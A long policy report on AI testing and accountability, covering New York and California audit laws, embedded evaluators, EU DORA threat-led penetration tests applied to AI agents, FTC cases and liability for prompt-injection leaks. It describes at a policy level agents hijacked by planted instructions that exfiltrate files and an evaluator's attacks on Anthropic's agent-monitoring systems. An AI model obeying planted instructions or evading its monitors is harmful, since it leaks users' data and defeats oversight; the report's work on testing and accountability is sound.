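New York's RAISE Act does not require audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, requires large developers to describe in detail how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Illinois has the same rule. A developer could comply by stating truthfully that no outside evaluator was involved.

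Giving an evaluator access before release doesn't count as deploying the model under either state's law, so early testing doesn't trigger the duty to publish. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to keep evaluators out until launch.

New York sets the same penalties as Illinois and, like Illinois, can penalise a developer for not following its own framework. The Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further publication requirements. The office might use this power to ask for the details needed to interpret a failure rate, such as the number of attempts and whether the filters were on. The power would be harder to read as permission to order an attack test.

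A bill introduced in May 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would add annual verification by a third party. Its subject is again compliance with the developer's framework, but several of its terms are stronger than those in Illinois:

- The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary of the report.
- The state could inspect the full report without redactions.
- The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the findings.
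- The verifier would point out where the framework was too vague to assess properly.
- State regulations would set the level of access, and from 2029 developers could hire only accredited verifiers.

The fourth term would reduce the incentive to write an empty framework. The last term would let the state require access to a working model, which the Illinois Act leaves uncertain. The developer would still choose and pay its accredited verifier.

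### California regulates the evaluators

California approved two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. Both laws differ from their earlier drafts, which some summaries still describe.

SB 813 creates a status for "independent verification organisations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the existing Government Operations Agency runs the scheme and must develop application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to run it.

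Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. This requirement is the law's best opportunity for adaptive testing, since the agency could favour applicants that design new attacks over those that run public test sets, though it could equally accept a fixed benchmark. Verifiers may charge market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the outcome. They must reach their conclusions free of the assessed company's control, and the agency must have procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have cybersecurity lapses or serious conflicts of interest.

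State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and his office says it establishes independent evaluations of AI. His office also calls the framework voluntary, which is closer to the text, since the bill explicitly does not require companies to engage a verifier to develop or operate an AI system. A company that does engage one gives up little, and a completed audit may count as evidence if someone later sues over harm.

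The law doesn't entitle buyers to see the result for a particular model. Verifiers report annually to the agency and the Legislature on their standards, methods and funding. A buyer could use that information, if it becomes public, to choose a tester, but could compare two products only if both companies released their results.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more widely. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

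Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit. Dropping the waiting period weakens the law considerably, because an auditor who hopes to join the company next year has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating for a job.

SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term in the same sense, a firm hired only to look for jailbreaks probably won't have to register. This would spare small testing groups some cost and paperwork, but buyers couldn't rely on the register to find competent attackers, since a registered auditor might never have tried to break a model.

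Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards further audit requirements and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The timetable suggests a later date, since Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028 and California's register may not open until 2029. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before any state has certified them.

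### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have promised some outside scrutiny before the laws require it. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing the company to embedded third-party evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

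Outsiders often don't know what to ask for, whether they come for an annual audit or a short visit. METR, for example, got most of OpenAI's transcripts on the Hugging Face attack only after noticing gaps in the first set. An embedded evaluator could fix this problem. Someone who is there all year can also test a safeguard again after the developer changes it, which UK AISI was unable to do with GPT-5.5.

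The same closeness can make evaluators less independent. They may depend on the developer for information and goodwill, and METR admitted that concern for future invitations influenced how it wrote its report. The value of embedded evaluators for attack testing will depend on whether they can choose their own attacks and publish the results without the developer's approval. An evaluator who attends safety meetings but can't attack the model would be closer to an Illinois auditor.

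On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. "External auditor" could mean a firm that reads the company's records or one that attacks its models, so the accord's value for attack testing depends on what each company tells its auditor to do.

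State law could give these promises some force. If a developer writes its commitment to embedded evaluators into its published framework, New York (from 2027) and Illinois (from 2028) can penalise it for failing to follow that framework. The developer could avoid a penalty by amending the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own, and the accord is voluntary. A federal statute could qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to hire verification organisations that the federal government licenses and oversees. Virginia has ordered a study of a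 similar system.

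## Compulsory attack tests of European banks

European Union law already makes large banks hire outsiders to attack their computer systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial institutions to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Hired attackers spend several months trying to break into the institution's working systems, using methods chosen for that institution, while its security staff don't know about the test. DORA covers computer systems in general, but it settles several things that the American laws on AI evaluation leave open, including how long an attack must last and who can reject an unsuitable tester.

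European central banks developed the test method before DORA, as a framework called TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming), and the European Central Bank (ECB) updated it in February 2025 to match DORA. The detailed rules are in a technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU closely. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) makes clear that only DORA and the standard are binding, but authorities still rely on the framework. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU* reports the ECB's view that running a test from the technical standard alone would be challenging.

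DORA also requires ordinary tests at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database). These include scans, questionnaires and conventional penetration tests, which are usually short, according to ABBL (2026), Luxembourg's bankers' association. A scan for known flaws is much like a static test set, whereas a threat-led test is adaptive because the testers design the attack for one target and can revise it along the way.

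### One test from start to finish

| Stage | Time allowed | The authority's part |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | First documents within 3 months of notice, scope within 6 | Orders the test, approves the scope, can reject the testers |
| Threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks | Approves the intelligence report |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Approves the plan, receives weekly reports |
| Reports and replay | Attackers' report within 4 weeks of the attack, defenders' report and replay within 10 | Checks that both reports are complete |
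| Findings and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of that check | Approves the summary of findings, issues an attestation |

An authority first decides which institutions to test. The standard list includes banks that regulators class as systemically important, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest exchanges, insurers and payment firms. The authority can exempt an institution whose risks don't justify a test, and can add others. The ECB is the authority for significant banks (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025), and national authorities handle the rest. The *TIBER-MT and DORA TLPT-MT National Implementation Document* (2025) from Malta's regulator, the MFSA, therefore excludes significant banks. Some countries were slow to start. Greece adopted its version only in late October 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Επιτροπή Κεφαλαιαγοράς* (2026), with a test team drawn from the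 central bank and the securities regulator.

The authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate for each test. The technical standard encourages the authority to keep them out of the bank's ordinary supervision during the test, partly so that the bank treats it as a chance to learn.

The bank forms a small control team, which runs the test and keeps it secret from other staff. This team lists all the bank's critical or important functions and must give a reason for each one it leaves out of the test. For the functions it includes, the team names the systems that support them and sets "flags", the targets the attackers will try to reach. The bank's management body and the authority must both approve this scope.

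An outside firm then studies who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked staff passwords, lookalike web addresses, details that employees have posted online and bank data for sale on criminal markets. It proposes scenarios with different kinds of attacker, and the head of the control team selects at least three. One of them may involve a possible future threat instead of a known one.

The attackers work on live systems and can change their methods or targets if the head of the control team and the test managers agree. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test also covers the later stages of an attack. The attackers' report must list every leg-up, since breaking in unaided is a more serious finding than moving around after being let in. If an employee notices the attack, the control team proposes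 a way to continue without revealing the test. In exceptional circumstances, the head of the control team can suspend a test that threatens to cause damage.

The defenders learn about the test only when the attack is over. Both sides write reports and then replay the attack together, comparing what the attackers did with what the defenders saw. In a joint exercise called purple teaming, they also examine weaknesses that the attackers had no chance to test. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan gives the cause, the remedy, who is responsible and the risk of leaving it unrepaired.

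The authority's attestation is meant to let authorities in other countries accept the test instead of repeating it. It records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack, any suppliers that took part and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to record whether the attackers reached any flags, so a bank can receive the same attestation whether they reached all of them or none.

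A test that uses the full time for preparation and closure, and the minimum for the attack, takes about 14 months, plus any time the authority needs for its approvals.

### Who may carry out the attack

The bank chooses and hires the testers, but it is not allowed to sign the contract if the authority considers them unqualified. The bank therefore has less freedom than an AI developer choosing an auditor in Illinois, though the authority can't impose a tester of its own.

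External testers must provide at least five references from earlier penetration tests or similar work. Their team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The intelligence firm needs three references, a manager with five years' experience and one other person with two years'. Both firms must have professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A single company may supply both teams if it keeps them separate.

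In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire people who fall short of the technical standard's detailed criteria, provided that it takes measures against the extra risk and records them. The EU's code of practice for AI developers handles a shortage differently, by letting a developer go without an outside evaluator if it can't find one. DORA's approach seems better for safety, because the test still takes place. (The attestation is presumably meant to disclose such exceptions, but the published standard refers to a paragraph that doesn't exist.)

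Significant banks may use only external testers. Other institutions may use their own staff if the authority approves and has checked for conflicts of interest. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members. All of them must have worked for the institution or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. The threat intelligence must still come from an outside provider. Every third test must use external testers, and a mixed team counts as internal, so an institution on a three-year cycle could go nine years between fully external tests.

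### Suppliers and pooled tests

Outside suppliers own much of the technology that banks use. Cloud services rose from 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to Debrecen Sun's *Upgrading Banks’ Capacity to Manage Digital Risks* (2026), which summarises an article by Anneli Tuominen of the ECB's Supervisory Board. If a supplier's service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's threat-led test and cooperate fully. The bank must arrange the supplier's participation and remains responsible for complying with DORA.

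An attack on a shared system could disrupt the supplier's other customers or expose their data. If the bank and the supplier expect this to affect customers outside DORA's scope, they can agree in writing on a pooled test. The supplier then hires an external tester itself, and one designated bank directs the test, which counts for every bank that takes part. At least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems.

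Pooling spares the supplier separate attacks by each of its customers, but the supplier then hires the testers who attack it. The designated bank directs the test and the authority is involved, which reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The parties "may agree" to a pooled test, but the law doesn't require them to. If they don't agree, the bank still has a contractual right to the supplier's cooperation, but may have to enforce it against a much larger company.

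EU authorities also oversee 19 technology providers that they have designated as critical to the financial system. Mondaq's *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* explains that the authorities can inspect these providers, demand information from them and issue recommendations to them. The authorities can therefore raise a provider's weaknesses without going through each bank.

### What is known about results, cost and shortages

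DORA doesn't require banks to publish their results, and the technical standard forbids testers to disclose them without authorisation. Supervisors see the findings, and Tuominen describes the tests as informing both banks and supervisors about weaknesses. But outsiders can't use the findings to estimate how often attackers succeed.

Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's yearly supervisory review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and information technology at 92% of lenders. This figure doesn't measure the share of banks that an attacker could break into, because a deficiency in such a review could be poor record-keeping.

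Under the rules, a test takes a minimum of roughly 36 weeks of skilled labour (three testers working full time for 12 weeks), plus the intelligence, planning, reports and the bank's own staff. A large bank can easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for a small company selling an AI product.

The technical standard's exception for underqualified testers shows that its drafters expected some shortages. MyBusinessFuture's *DORA Threat-Led-Penetration-Tests Q1 2026* (2026) reports that the first tests are under way in Germany and that threat intelligence is the bottleneck. This is weak evidence because it comes from a trade magazine, not a supervisor.

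### Using the method on AI products

DORA's definition of scope is broad enough to cover AI, since it includes all the technologies behind the functions under test. If a bank used an AI agent to process payments, a test of its payments function could include the agent. An outsider would have trouble finding out whether any test had included an AI agent, because only the parties involved receive the scope document, and even the attestation lists functions, not systems.

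The ECB's main concern in its letter to banks of 7 July 2026 was that attackers would use AI. According to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), the letter gave significant banks until 31 October to submit action plans. Attackers who use AI to work faster are a different problem from a bank's own AI agent following instructions planted in a document. A threat-led test could include a planted-instruction attack even if no criminal group had yet tried one on a bank, because one of the test's scenarios may involve a future threat.

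Testing on live systems would be valuable for AI agents, since many failures depend on what the agent can reach. PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork through a route that a test of the model alone would have missed. The technical standard also has useful rules for limiting damage. Testers may not add out-of-scope systems without authorisation, must have kill switches tied to the scope and dates, and must remove their tools afterwards. Weekly progress reports suit human attackers who work over months, but UK AISI's experience in July shows that they would be far too slow for an AI agent, so a test with an AI attacker would also need live monitoring.

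Developers' published figures on jailbreaks don't show how quickly they detect and ban suspicious accounts, a safeguard OpenAI partly relies on. A test kept secret from the monitoring staff could measure this if a few people at the developer knew about it. DORA provides a model for this arrangement, since a bank's control team may include staff from its suppliers.

DORA's confidential reports would also suit AI products, because the people who can repair a weakness get the full details and potential attackers don't. But besides an attestation that a test took place, a buyer should at least learn the attack success rate, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. Threat-led tests aren't designed to produce such a rate, because reaching a flag once proves that a route exists. An attack on an AI agent may fail on one try and succeed on the next, so testers could measure the success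 rate after the covert phase by repeating the attacks many times on a copy of the agent.

The three-year cycle is too slow for AI products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. A bank that received notice of a test when Opus 4.8 came out could have switched models twice before its scope document was due. The authority can order more frequent tests, but each one takes about 14 months, which is too long to keep up with releases every two months.

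When software changes, DORA's rule for clearing houses and securities depositories is a better guide than periodic threat-led testing. They must assess vulnerabilities before every deployment or redeployment of an application, whatever the date of their last threat-led test. Ordinary banks also have a strong reason to test changes, since Tuominen reports that IT changes caused 38% of major technology incidents in 2025. For an AI agent, the buyer could require a short adaptive test before each new model goes live and a long covert test every few years.

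Permission is harder to arrange, because a bank can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on a model that a developer runs for thousands of other customers. Planting instructions in documents that the bank's own agent reads poses little risk to those customers, though it may still breach the developer's terms of use. Attacking the developer's servers or shared filters could affect every customer. DORA's duty to cooperate applies to the bank's direct supplier, and only if the service supports a critical or important function. If that supplier is a software company using another developer's model, it has to get the developer's cooperation itself, which is the difficulty that GSA's contractors complained about.

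A pooled test would suit a model that many banks use. If the developer consented, the banks could share the cost of having one tester attack the developer's safeguards. Each bank would still have to test its own agent.

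## Liability and insurance when a robustness claim proves wrong

A bank that learns of a weakness from a threat-led test can fix it privately. If a real attack exposes the weakness, someone has to bear the loss, and the vendor's attack success rate may become evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator can also act earlier if the vendor can't support its claim of robustness.

### Two cases from the Federal Trade Commission

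The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. In December 2024 it announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold face-recognition software to makers of products such as home security systems. IntelliVision's website claimed that its anti-spoofing technology "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC alleged that the company lacked sufficient testing to support such an unqualified claim. It did not allege that anyone had fooled the software.

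IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's order, it may not make claims about accuracy or resistance to spoofing unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. Qualified people must have done the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate and reliable. The company must document the methods and results, along with any information that contradicts the results. It may rely on a third party's tests.

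The order took effect in January 2025, according to *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, a note from Faegre Drinker, a law firm that sells advice to businesses. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine, but the FTC warned that each violation could cost up to $51,744.

The order binds only IntelliVision, but it suggests what the FTC would expect of a vendor claiming that its agent can't be hijacked. A static test set would be weak support for that claim, since the retest of twelve defences showed how little such tests reveal about new attacks. A narrower claim, such as "0.5% of attempts succeeded in our test", is easier to defend, but the vendor may still have to consider how buyers will understand it. In a statement attached to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson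 argued that a company using an ambiguous term must be able to support every reasonable reading of it. He was discussing "bias", but the 0.5% figure is ambiguous too, since a buyer could reasonably take it to mean the share of scenarios in which an attacker ever succeeds.

The second case concerns accuracy, not attacks. Workado advertised that its detector could tell AI-written from human text with 98.3% accuracy. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* alleges that Workado neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had trained it on research abstracts for an undergraduate thesis, and the 98.3% came from academic text. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text. The students' published results showed at best 74.5% accuracy on non-academic text, where the model recognised only 53.2% of AI-written passages.

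The FTC's announcement said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate, and unfairly compared it to a coin toss. If half the passages in the students' test were AI-written, the two results together imply that the model correctly identified about 96% of the human-written ones, while a coin toss would identify only half. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had built the model themselves. Workado still had no support for claiming 98.3% accuracy on the text its customers submitted.

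The consent order against Workado requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" for any claim about how well its detectors work, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). Workado must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A similar duty for robustness claims would help buyers a great deal if the description had to include the attempt budget and whether the attacks were adaptive.

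Commissioners approved both orders unanimously, under different chairs. Neither order compensates customers, and a vendor can avoid this kind of case by publishing no claim.

### What the European directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is meant to compensate victims. It makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

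The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. Its recitals, which explain the articles, specify that this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. Information isn't a product, so it is open to dispute whether the directive covers harm that someone suffers by acting on a chatbot's answer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, and a security weakness can itself make a product defective. A warning that prompt injection remains possible would not by itself make an unsafe agent legally safe. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court also considers whether it failed to do so, which could matter to a company selling a prompt injection filter.

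The company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the agent's manufacturer and can be liable for a defective model inside it. The model's developer can be liable too, unless it proves that the defect came from the agent's design. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the companies owe.

Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof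 excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut all these presumptions.

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that a German bill had its first parliamentary reading in March. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Published drafts already differ on disclosure and some defences, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). All three law firms are paid to guide companies through such differences, so they have some reason to emphasise them.

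### A leak and two failure rates

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and sends a customer's files to an attacker. The attack success rate had been 0.5% in the vendor's own tests and 30% in an outside test. The table shows the main legal routes.

| Route | Who can claim | For what | Use of the 30% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Individuals only | Nothing for the leak alone | Evidence of a defect, if there is damage the directive covers |
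| EU data protection law | People whose personal data leaked | Financial loss and distress | Challenges the claim that security was adequate |
| US negligence | Those to whom the vendor owed a duty of care | Often nothing for purely financial loss | Shows what the vendor knew or should have known |
| US contract | The customer | Loss, usually up to a cap | Shows a breach if the contract promised better |

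The European Union's Product Liability Directive does a lot for claimants, but it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Under its recitals, leaking data doesn't count as destroying it, and neither a breach of privacy nor a purely financial loss creates liability by itself. A company can't claim for its own losses under the directive.

If the agent also deletes the originals, as in one of CAISI's test tasks, an individual could then claim the cost of restoring private files, but not files also used for work. If a free backup exists, there may be no loss to compensate.

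In that case, the claimant could use the 30% figure to show that the claim for compensation is plausible and ask for the records behind the 0.5% figure. Those records might show that the vendor had replayed old attacks or tested with safeguards that the customer didn't have. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An outside test that had already found the weakness would defeat that defence, even if the vendor had never read the results.

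The court would also need to know what each figure counted. If 0.5% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts is

1 − 0.995^71 ≈ 30%

The two tests may therefore have found the same weakness. If so, the vendor did not measure badly, but that hardly shows the product was safe, since an attacker can plant instructions on many pages.

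People whose personal data were in the leaked files could bring claims under the EU's data protection law. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful hack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation responsible for the data must prove its security was appropriate. That organisation may be the vendor's customer, which would then need the vendor's test records to defend itself.

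### The same leak in an American court

A negligence claim in the United States depends on whether the vendor took reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula. Reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate this, but the formula shows why the failure rate matters.

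Suppose a leak would cost a customer $1 million and attackers target one customer in ten each year. At the vendor's attack success rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.005 × $1 million, or $500 a year. At the outside test's rate of 30%, it is $30,000. Leaving out a safeguard that would stop the attack for $5,000 per customer looks reasonable at the vendor's rate but careless at the outside test's. A vendor that knew of the outside test, or should have known, would struggle to defend that choice with its own figure.

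The customer's negligence claim may still fail, because many states bar such claims for purely financial loss, especially between parties with a contract. What the customer can recover then depends mostly on the contract. AI vendors' standard business terms commonly offer the service "as is", exclude indirect losses, and cap the vendor's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $60,000 that year and lost $1 million would recover at most $60,000. The terms may also state that the written contract is the whole agreement, which makes it hard for the customer to rely on a figure from a system card or a sales presentation.

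Courts usually enforce these terms between businesses, with fraud as the main exception. A vendor that quoted 0.5% to win a sale while hiding a 30% result could face a claim that the cap doesn't limit, but the customer would have to prove what the vendor knew and intended. People whose data leaked never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't bind them. The European Union also forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person under the directive.

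A large customer can negotiate for a contract that sets a maximum attack success rate and specifies the test used to measure it. The vendor's figure would then be a contractual promise rather than just a description of the product.

### When not testing is cheaper

An unfavourable test result can later help a claimant prove that the vendor knew of a danger, so a vendor may save money by not testing its product.

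Testing can make a product safer and still raise the damages its developer expects to pay, because the test record can help a victim win in court. Let p be the chance of harm without a test, and q the lower chance once the developer has tested and made repairs. Let a be the victim's chance of winning in court without a test record, and b the higher chance with one. For a loss L, the developer expects to pay p × a × L without the test and q × b × L with it. Suppose the test halves the chance of harm from 2% to 1% but triples the victim's chance of winning from 20% to 60%. For a loss of $10 million, the expected payment rises from $40,000 to $60,000, not counting the cost of the test.

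The problem is smaller where liability doesn't depend on fault. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product whether or not it knew of the defect. If victims would win 60% of the time in either case, the same test cuts the expected payment from $120,000 to $60,000. Test records can still help a claimant prove the defect, so manufacturers keep some incentive to avoid creating them.

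It is unclear how much this affects AI developers. Anthropic publishes failure rates that a claimant could quote, so fear of lawsuits hasn't stopped all testing. Developers also can't easily remain ignorant when outsiders can attack the product and publish what they find. The incentive probably affects what a developer writes down and how far it lets outsiders investigate more than whether it tests. OpenAI kept the adequacy of its safeguards out of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which is consistent with legal caution, although it may have had other reasons.

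### Safe harbours, duties to test and privileged reports

A safe harbour would protect a developer from some claims if an approved body had certified its product. This would reward developers for allowing outside testing. But victims would bear the losses from the body's mistakes, and a certificate based on a static test set could protect a product that any competent attacker can break. Developers would also prefer lenient certifiers, and the certificate might cover a version no longer on sale.

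Early versions of California's SB 813 offered certified developers protection against claims for personal injury and property damage. The final text offers weaker protection, under which a completed audit may count as evidence in a later lawsuit. This is better for victims, because a court can weigh the audit against an outside test that contradicts it, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit. No EU country could adopt the stronger version for claims under the Product Liability Directive, because the EU bars national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive's unless the directive allows them.

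Another proposal is to make testing compulsory, so that developers can't choose to remain ignorant of their products' weaknesses. The EU AI Act already requires testing for the most capable models. But the duty must define the test well, or a developer could comply by using a weak attacker and allowing it few attempts. The cost would also fall hardest on small vendors that build agents on other companies' models. A lighter duty would be reasonable for those vendors' agents that can't send messages, spend money or delete files.

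The third proposal would keep test reports out of court. American law similarly protects safety reports that hospitals send to recognised patient safety organisations, so that staff will report errors candidly. Ordinary legal privilege is less dependable. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. The bank had commissioned the report through lawyers, but the court reasoned that it would have needed a similar report anyway.

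A broad privilege for test results would deprive victims of the best evidence about what a vendor knew. It would also let a vendor advertise its good results and hide the bad ones. A narrower rule could protect the details of attacks and the testers' candid comments but leave the success rates, attempt budgets and dates open to claimants. A vendor that cited a test in its marketing would lose the privilege for that whole series of tests. Some developers would test less under this rule than under a broad privilege, so it works best alongside a duty to test.

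### Insurers as buyers of attack tests

An insurer that covers leaks has its own reason to want an accurate failure rate. In the example above, the expected yearly loss per customer was $500 on the vendor's figure and $30,000 on the outsider's. An insurer that based its premium on the vendor's figure would lose money quickly if the outsider's were correct.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, is trying to build a business that links testing of AI agents to insurance. Its AIUC-1 standard combines a review of a vendor's policies and controls with technical tests by outsiders, including jailbreak and prompt injection attempts. Vendors that meet the standard can use the certificate to reassure customers and seek insurance.

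The company promotes both the certificate and the insurance, so it benefits if the standard succeeds. That could make it strict, because paying claims on weak agents is expensive. But if other insurers carry most of the risk, it could earn more by certifying many agents than by rejecting poor ones. A buyer should ask who pays the claims and whether the testers revised their attacks for the agent in question, because a certificate alone doesn't show either.

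Other insurers have been reducing their exposure. Verisk, which sells standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. Insurers benefit from exclusions, so these don't prove that AI risks are uninsurable, but a vendor can't assume its existing policy would pay for a hijacked agent. General liability policies often exclude lost or leaked data anyway, so the wording of a vendor's cyber policy matters more.

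An insurer can also refuse to pay if the vendor misstated an important fact when applying for cover. A vendor that reported its own 0.5% and left out a 30% result it knew about could lose its cover when customers began to claim. A vendor that had never commissioned an outside test would have no such result to disclose, so insurers that want to know the real rate need to require the test.

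## Proposals on testers' independence and access, and a worked contract

An insurer or buyer that wants to know a product's real failure rate has to commission a test. It must then decide how much access the tester needs and how to keep the tester independent of the vendor. Most researchers who have made proposals on access and independence were considering audits of whole AI companies, and only some of their recommendations help a tester attack a single product.

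### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with only black-box access mostly find the problems they thought to look for. Auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to an input bring the model closer to failing. They can also retrain the model to see whether it still has knowledge it refuses to share, or alter its internal states directly to expose failures that are hard to reach through text.

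Much of this helps with audits that have nothing to do with attacks. The table separates the two uses.

| Access | What it adds for adaptive attack tests | What it adds for other audits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Attacks by hand, automated search, attacks borrowed from open models | Scores for accuracy, bias and dangerous skills |
| Grey-box | Filter verdicts and word probabilities that show which attempts came close | More precise estimates of ability from fewer samples |
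| White-box | Attacks calculated from the weights, attacks on internal states | Searches for hidden knowledge, better explanations of decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Design documents and past failures that show where to aim | Checks on training data, company procedures and published claims |

Knowledge of a company's systems can matter to testers as much as access to model weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The attacks revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which METR considered "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

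Nobody appears to have tested one commercial product with the same attackers at every level of access, so it is unclear how much each additional level helps them in practice.

### What a white-box result tells a buyer

Suppose a tester with full access to a model finds an attack that works. If the attack is a piece of text, a real attacker could send it too, so the weakness is real, but the test doesn't show how long someone without the weights would need to find it. If the tester altered the model's internal states instead, there may be no email or web page that has the same effect. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of attack succeeded before treating a white-box failure rate as a forecast of how often real attacks will succeed.

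Keeping the weights secret doesn't rule out white-box methods either. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who calculated an attack on an open model and then reused it against those two. When a product runs on a model that anyone can download, attackers have the weights too, so a white-box test of that model is realistic.

When a white-box test finds nothing, that is usually better evidence than when a black-box test finds nothing, provided the attacks were good. Attacks calculated from a model's weights work less well on text than on images, because a tester can change a pixel by a tiny amount but not a word. Casper and colleagues accept that attacks written by people are among the most effective against language models. A tester that used only the weights could easily miss them.

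For an agent built on a closed model, the buyer mainly needs to know what outsiders can do to the finished product, with its filters and fixed rules in place. A black-box test is the most direct way to find out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the related argument that querying a system shows how it behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

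### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluators' access into three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time:

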